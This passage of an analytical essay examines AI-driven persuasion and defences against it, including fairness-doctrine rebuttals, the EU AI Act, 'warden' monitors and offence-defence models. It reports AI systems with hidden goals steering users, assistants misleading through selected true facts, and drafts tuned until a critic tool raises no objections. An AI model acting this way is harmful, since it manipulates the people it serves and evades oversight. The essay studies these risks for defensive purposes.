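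The default is least dependable when the developer has a stake in the answer. If a user asks an assistant whether governments should restrict AI companies, or whether to cancel her subscription, the developer supplies both the argument and the opponent. Even without dishonest instructions, thousands of small choices in training could leave the case against the company slightly weaker. As the ten-piece example showed, a weak opponent can be more misleading than none.

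A rival company would have a strong incentive to have its assistant give her a good case for cancelling. That assistant would be less useful on regulation, where AI companies may share an interest. Forethought suggests that organisations with better incentives but less money could focus on testing the tools that richer companies build. Testers could ask an assistant to argue both sides of questions about its own developer and have independent experts compare the results.

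### Making the sender carry the reply

A government can also require whoever carries a persuasive message to carry a rebuttal, as the United States did with cigarette advertising. From 1949, under a policy called the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, required stations to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. In 1967, after a complaint by the lawyer John Banzhaf, the commission ruled that the doctrine applied to cigarette advertisements.

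Stations had to broadcast a significant number of anti-smoking messages, though they didn't have to give opponents equal time, and in practice they ran roughly one for every three advertisements. These replies had nearly everything the voter's chat lacks. Health organisations knew what the advertisements claimed and had evidence against them. Their messages appeared on the same channels, so viewers didn't have to look for them, and the tobacco companies had no control over what they said.

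Annual cigarette consumption per adult fell about 7% while the messages ran, from 4,280 in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, according to figures from the US Department of Agriculture. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. Stations no longer had to carry the replies because there were no more advertisements to answer, and most of the replies disappeared. Consumption rose again, reaching 4,148 per adult in 1973.

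*The Demand for Cigarettes* (Hamilton, 1972) estimated that the replies had reduced smoking several times as much as the advertising had increased it. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) used a national survey of people aged 12 to 17 and found that the share who smoked was about three percentage points lower while the replies were on the air than in the months before.

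This is unusually good real-world evidence that a reply can work even when the persuader has more airtime. But it isn't an experiment, because the replies ran nationwide and left no comparable group of Americans who saw only the advertisements. Other changes may also have affected smoking. Cigarette packets had carried health warnings since 1966, taxes were changing, and tobacco companies moved much of their advertising into print after the ban. The rise after 1970 fits the idea that the replies had mattered more than the advertisements, but it can't show how much more.

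A similar duty would be harder to apply to chatbots. The commission dealt with a limited number of licensed stations, and anyone with a television could check whether they complied. A chatbot may give each person a different argument in private. American courts accepted the fairness doctrine partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, and a law that forced a campaign's chatbot to carry its opponent's case would probably face the same objection. The commission abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

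The European Union's AI Act restricts the persuader instead of adding an opponent. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act separately bans AI systems that harmfully exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

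These rules would cover an AI that charms a lonely person out of her savings, though the criminals running it are unlikely to obey them. The rules might well not cover the voter's assistant, because its statements are true, a court might see its selection of facts as ordinary advocacy, and it would be hard to show that one badly informed vote had significantly harmed him.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. As with the state laws on campaign chatbots, the voter wouldn't have to be told which side the assistant was on. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The duties this brings don't apply yet, but they include keeping records, which could help an authority find out what a chatbot has been telling people. None of these rules gives the "yes"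 campaign a chance to reply.

California already has a simpler remedy for ballot measures. It sends voters an official guide with arguments for and against each statewide measure, followed by each side's rebuttal. The state doesn't need to see anyone's private chat, and voters don't have to install anything. The guide can't include a rebuttal to what the assistant says the night before the election, and people may not open it. But if the voter received and read a guide like this, he would very likely find out about the unsafe bridge.

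### When a few informed people are enough

The strongest reply to premise 4 is that rebuttals don't have to reach everyone. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short post that deliberately presents only the optimistic case, argues that some benefits need only a few users. Journalists could use AI to search public sources. Lawyers, economists and academics could trace where a claim came from and use their influence. A few key decision-makers could have assistants that warn them about manipulation. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which give millions of people better forecasts although almost nobody looks at the satellite data.

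A tool that tracked the origins of claims could help Rushing's politician. It could show anyone on his staff that most of the evidence against his adviser came from one AI. The politician wouldn't need to understand the tool, only to believe a colleague who showed him the result. Protecting him also takes far less effort than protecting every voter, because he is one person with many advisers.

Informed intermediaries can also help the public. When a national campaign's chatbot gives thousands of people the same misleading argument, one reporter who talks to it can expose the argument. Rival candidates and people who dislike the campaign will repeat the story. Many of the people targeted will never hear it, but enough might that the tactic does the campaign more harm than good.

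Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from this kind of deterrence, because people lie less when they expect others to catch them. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* found no detectable deterrent effect on X users who had been corrected. Exposure may deter politicians and companies more, because they have more of a reputation to lose than most X users, but that is only a reasonable guess.

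How far intermediaries can help depends mainly on whether they see the problem and whether one response can protect many people.

| Harm | Who could step in | Is it enough if only they use defensive tools? |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading claim in a national campaign | Journalists and rival candidates | Often, because one exposure can protect many voters |
| A politician misled about policy or staff | Advisers, civil servants and opponents | Often, if they don't depend on the same AI |
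| A biased assistant in a local ballot campaign | A local reporter or the other campaign | Sometimes, if anyone investigates and voters hear about it |
| A companion app that turns a user against her family | Relatives, friends or a regulator | Seldom in time for her |
| Fraud against one person | Relatives or her bank | Rarely, unless they notice before she pays |

Depending on a small group of journalists, officials and advisers is risky if they all rely on one AI tool, because anyone who biases that tool can mislead everybody who trusts them. A manipulator could then target a few hundred professionals instead of millions of voters. Using tools from different developers and checking original documents would reduce this risk, but both take time, and busy people use AI in large part to save time.

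The voter is somewhere in the middle of the table. If the town has a newspaper with a reporter free to test his assistant, the reporter could expose it. The "yes" campaign could run the same test, but he might dismiss its findings as a political attack. His best protection may be a friend who reads about ballot measures and whose advice he already takes. She doesn't need access to his chat, since she can mention the bridge when the subject comes up.

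A fraud victim can't rely on that kind of indirect help. The fraudster invents a story just for her, so no public rebuttal addresses it, and a newspaper article about romance scams won't identify her own companion as a scammer. She may also have promised to keep the relationship secret. Her bank can see an unusual payment but not the conversation behind it. If the bank delays the transfer and she shows her daughter the messages, her daughter will have a few days to try to undo months of the fraudster's persuasion.

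## Whether better AI helps manipulators or defenders more

The fraud victim's daughter could ask an AI how to explain the scam to her mother, and the fraudster could ask the same AI how to prepare the mother for that talk. Whether a better model would help the daughter or the fraudster more depends on the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders". In persuasion, the balance tilts towards offence if the same advance in AI, or the same sum of money, helps manipulators more than it helps the people protecting their targets.

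Asking whether better AI helps manipulators or defenders more can mean asking who gains more from a more capable model, who pays less to reach each person, or who deploys their tools first. These questions can have different answers. For example, a rebuttal that always persuades people who see it alongside the lie is of little use if it costs ten times as much to deliver, or if it arrives after people have come to rely on the manipulator's product.

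### One skill with two uses

A debater who wants to expose what the voter's assistant has left out has to work out which fact would change the voter's mind, state it so that he can check it, and prepare for his objections. The assistant needs the same abilities to get him to vote "no". In Costello and colleagues' first two studies, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them.

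Research on debate could therefore help manipulators too. Debate training rewards a system for convincing a judge and relies on an opponent to make honesty the best strategy. Anyone can then run the trained model without an opponent and still use its skill at convincing. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters, unlike their consultants, learned arguments that also worked on a second judge, which would be useful to a campaign as well as to a debate researcher. Both judges were AI models, though, so the result doesn't show that a debate-trained model would win more votes.

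How much harm this does depends on where developers deploy the debating skill. A developer who uses debate in training and then releases only an honest assistant gives manipulators little help, but releasing a strong debater that will argue any side on request helps anyone who wants to persuade others for their own gain. Even a tool that only criticises arguments can be misused, because an operator can run his assistant's drafts through it and rewrite them until it raises no objections. Keeping the tool secret would prevent this, but would also rule out the outside audits that Forethought recommends.

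The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem in computer security, where tools that find software flaws also help people exploit them. Persuasion seems harder to defend against in one respect, because a company can send every user a fix for a software flaw, but nobody has a comparable way to make voters notice missing facts.

### What a more capable model adds

Raw capability has so far made a modest difference to persuasion. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much computing power increased persuasion by 1.6 points when all the models were pooled. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points and the newer GPT-4o 11.8, although GPT-4.5 is thought to be considerably larger.

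Capability may matter little for defence as well. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to an honest opponent inside a private chat. 120 people each discussed four decisions, such as which of three funds to invest in, with an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but couldn't block anything. The manipulative AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was the weaker model.

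The researchers then ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models played the targets. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of the conversations without a warden. A warden no more capable than the target cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. Adding even the weakest warden therefore lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points, while upgrading to the strongest lowered it by less than three more.

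This is encouraging because it suggests that protecting people from the most advanced AI may not require equally advanced AI. But the participants had already read the relevant facts, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' expected returns, so the warden mostly had to point them back to what they knew. It couldn't do that for the voter, who has never read about the unsafe bridge.

The warden also made people warier of honest AIs, and the share who made the right choice with an honest AI's help fell by 8.6 points. That sounds like a small price for a 35-point fall in manipulation, but half of the study's conversations were manipulative. Let p be the share of conversations that are manipulative in ordinary life, and suppose that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The warden breaks even when

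35p = 8.6(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 20%. If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, a warden that is always on does more harm than good by this measure. The real threshold may be lower, because some false alarms did little damage. People who refused a coding assistant access to a folder, for example, often offered it the particular files it needed. Still, the calculation favours putting wardens where manipulation is common or ruinous, such as conversations about sending money, over running them all day.

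### Who pays less for each person

Simon cites an estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by advertising. It comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at about $3.63 each. Generating the chatbot's replies cost another 5 cents per conversation. They assumed that 100 conversations would win five votes, which works out to $74 a vote. Paying people to chat lowered the figure to $53 or $48.

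The chatbot's cost advantage over advertising depends on an assumption that favors the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns usually have very small effects. They assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive. With the median answer for advertising, an advertisement would cost about $7 a vote, roughly a tenth of what the chatbot costs.

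On either estimate, the AI accounts for little more than 1% of what the campaign spends on each conversation, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total. The same goes for defenders. Excluding preliminary tests, Wachowiak and colleagues spent about $700 on 16,212 simulated conversations, or roughly 4 cents per conversation for all the AIs involved.

The operator of an assistant that people already use gets their attention for free, while the "yes" campaign has to pay for it and doesn't know whom the assistant has misled. In Wisconsin, about one in 100 of the voters contacted had a conversation with the chatbot. Campaign professionals quoted Chen and colleagues a price of $50 per 1,000 views for online advertisements. At that price, a rival would spend $5 showing an advertisement to all 100 voters to reach the one who had talked to the chatbot. Chen's team paid about as much for each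 conversation, but the rival's $5 shows that person an advertisement only once.

### A simple model of reach

A toy model shows why delivery matters so much. The numbers in it are invented. Let s be the average number of points by which a one-sided conversation shifts people's opinions, q the share of that shift a rebuttal removes in people who see it, and r the rebuttal's reach. Then

average shift = s × (1 − q × r)

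Suppose a conversation shifts people by 10 points and a rebuttal removes 80% of that shift in the people it reaches. The average shift is still 8.8 points if the rebuttal reaches 15% of the people targeted, and 5.2 points if it reaches 60%.

The same proportional increase in quality or reach has the same effect in the formula. But quality starts at 80% and can improve by only a quarter, while reach starts at 15% and could grow more than sixfold. A perfect rebuttal with 15% reach would lower the average from 8.8 to 8.5, and so would extending the existing rebuttal to 19% of targets.

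Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the latest version of their study of canvassers and debaters. They note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its effect on each of them, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

Reach can also determine which side gains from better AI. Suppose a new generation of models raises the one-sided shift from 10 points to 12, and a rebuttal now removes 90% of that shift instead of 80%.

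| Reach of the rebuttal | Average shift with current AI | Average shift with better AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 15% | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The same advance helps the manipulator if fewer than about 71% of targets see the rebuttal, and the defender if more do. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but whenever a new model improves both sides, the manipulator can use the improvement on every target, while the defender can use it only on those who see the rebuttal.

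In the model, the manipulator picks targets without regard to who is protected. Suppose the 60% reach comes from an app on people's phones, and the manipulator can tell who has it. The manipulator then talks only to the other 40%, and the average shift among those targeted goes back up to 10. The app still protects its users, but a campaign that can talk to only 2% of voters loses nothing by avoiding them. Some of this selection would happen without planning, because people who install such an app are probably more suspicious to begin with.

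Defences attached to content are harder to evade by choosing different people, because a note on a public post appears to every reader, including those who would never install anything. The manipulator can still switch to another channel, such as private chats. Defences attached to people would work better if manipulators couldn't detect them. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house can try the next, but hidden alarms make every house in the street risky. An operator using an assistant to manipulate people would face the same risk if a warden might be reading any conversation.

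### The case that manipulators gain more

In 2020, Kokotajlo gave several reasons for expecting persuasion to improve faster than defences against it. Persuasion tools improve with data and language models, which were both advancing quickly. AI had made it easy to measure traits such as a person's ideology, so developers could train systems to change those traits. People have traditionally defended themselves by learning to recognise propagandists' tricks, but those propagandists got slow and noisy feedback. An AI system can learn constantly from a whole population. He also suspected that many persuasive strategies work only after more trial and error than any human can manage. He labelled all of this speculation, and gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

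In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes estimated that a developer could collect 30 million examples of feedback for $100 million by paying people $20 an hour to have ten-minute chats with an AI and report their opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025. The model they used to pick the most persuasive replies was trained on 56,283 conversations, which would have cost less than $200,000 at Barnes's rates. The training signal is therefore as easy to get as she expected, but picking replies this way made the AI only modestly more persuasive. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round made them about five points more accurate but no more persuasive.

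Barnes also doubted the signal itself, since what people say right after a chat may not match what they later believe or do. Later results support her doubt. Shifts in opinion hardly predicted who would sign a petition, and they mostly faded within months. Companies whose assistants talk to the same people for months and can see what they do next are best placed to get a better signal.

In 2026, Wei Dai argued more broadly that AI advances fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get. Such feedback is available for mathematics, coding, and manipulation through flattery and plausible-sounding arguments, but not for philosophy or long-term strategy. Dai complained of still being unable to give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on it.

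Feedback is easy to get for some defensive work. Raters on X score thousands of notes, and AI writers now score higher than people there. It is even easier to check whether a quotation is genuine or a program runs. But there is no quick way to score whether an account of a ballot measure gives the unsafe bridge its proper weight. Dai's argument is therefore strongest where the manipulator relies on choosing which facts to present, and much weaker where the manipulator has to lie.

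### The case that defenders gain more

Optimists can point to experiments in which true claims had an advantage. Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, cites an evaluation in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. If that advantage arose because the models were bad at arguing for falsehoods, it will shrink as they improve. In Costello and colleagues' most recent study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 moved people further towards conspiracy theories than away from them.

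If the advantage comes from true claims having more evidence behind them, it should last, but only where someone can tell true claims from false ones. Listeners on their own apparently can't. In the study of canvassers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that inaccurate ones left people feeling they had learned just as much. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign the false claims at random. Even so, true claims seem to have an advantage mainly when something enforces accuracy, such as an instruction to be accurate or an opponent who checks, so anyone relying on that advantage has to provide the enforcement.

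Competition between AI companies could provide some protection. Finnveden hopes that AI companies, governments and opposition parties will get powerful tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access for users doesn't remove the suppliers' power. If both sides of a referendum use the same few models, the companies behind them can tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

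Rival companies have a commercial reason to test one another's assistants and expose bias in them. But Forethought warns that a tool may also disparage its rivals, and a user who hears two companies accuse each other of bias may learn only that both have a commercial motive.

### Moving first

Early advantages could last. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that good and bad information environments both tend to reinforce themselves. People with good tools and information are better at recognising which new tools to trust, and speakers have more reason to be honest where deceiving people is hard. By contrast, cults cut members off from friends who question the group, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden adds that people whose judgment has deteriorated far enough may no longer be able to recognise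 a better source. Finnveden also says it is unclear whether helpful or harmful AI abilities will come first.

Forethought also describes forces that have kept either process from growing unchecked. Spreading falsehoods used to take many willing helpers, and the more a regime distorted the truth, the more people opposed it. People also invented new ways to establish what was true. AI weakens the first restraint by replacing the helpers, and it could advance faster than people invent new ways to establish the truth, because people and institutions adapt at human speed.

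This account is plausible but has little empirical support. If honesty becomes self-reinforcing once deception gets harder, people should mislead others less after being corrected, but the study of corrected users on X found no detectable effect of that kind. Forethought's example of a technology that favours defence is provenance tracing, which shows where a claim came from and is hard to fake. It could help Rushing's politician but not the voter, whose assistant can cite a sound source for every sentence and still mislead.

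As of 2026, persuaders have a head start in at least one market, since Convos is selling campaign chatbots while the warden is a research prototype. According to Forethought, tracking misinformation well currently takes editorial judgment, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over building such tools, computing power will matter more, and manipulators can buy that as easily as anyone, so defenders have a reason to hurry.

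Starting early also has a political advantage. Finnveden observes that people are more willing to back a method of finding the truth before they know which of their opinions it will contradict. For example, a town could agree on a neutral tool for checking ballot arguments much more easily in a year without a divisive measure than in the month before a vote on bridges.

### What to build first

Money for protecting the public could go to improving debate, delivering rebuttals, or limiting persuasive uses of AI. Each choice depends on a claim that researchers could test.

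Improving debate would help if people are misled because rebuttals are weak, rather than missing. For blatant manipulation, the small gain from stronger wardens counts against this explanation, but subtler cases may differ. When people in the warden study had to choose between two job candidates, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of trade-offs for steering, and its 19-point effect on manipulation wasn't statistically significant. A good test would give people critics of different strengths while an AI misled them using only true statements. If the strongest critics protected people far better than the weakest, debate research would deserve more of the funding. Better critics would also raise fewer false alarms, so people might leave them switched on and see more rebuttals. The case for using debate to train AI models doesn't depend on the result of this test.

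Supporters of delivering rebuttals to people have to show that the rebuttals reach those who wouldn't look for them. Trials that measure only a tool's users can't show this. A better trial would offer the tool to a random half of a town's voters and compare the two halves, including those who ignored the offer. It would need to run long enough for manipulators to notice the tool and start targeting people who don't have it.

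Limits on persuasive uses work before anyone is misled, so they don't depend on reaching people afterward. Barnes suggested that developers prohibit manipulative uses of their products and avoid training on naive customer feedback, which rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear. Manipulators could still switch to models without these limits, such as the small open model that Hackenburg's team made more persuasive, which can run on a laptop.

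But someone running a model on a laptop would have to pay to reach an audience, as Chen's team did, while a popular assistant already has millions of users. Limits on the big assistants could therefore reduce manipulation considerably even if small models escaped them. Supporters of such limits would have to show that the rules could restrict manipulation without restricting honest persuasion, since a ban on changing people's minds would also stop an AI from talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. A rule against hidden interests, such as payments for favourable treatment, would be easier to apply than a rule against persuasion.

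On present evidence, the next funding should go to delivering rebuttals before building stronger debaters. Limits should come first where no rebuttal is likely to arrive in time, as when a companion app asks a lonely user for her savings. Two findings would change that order. If ordinary rebuttals did little against misleading selections of true facts, delivering more of them would achieve little and better critics would become urgent. If most people ignored a second opinion even when it appeared on the same screen, the case for limits would be much stronger.
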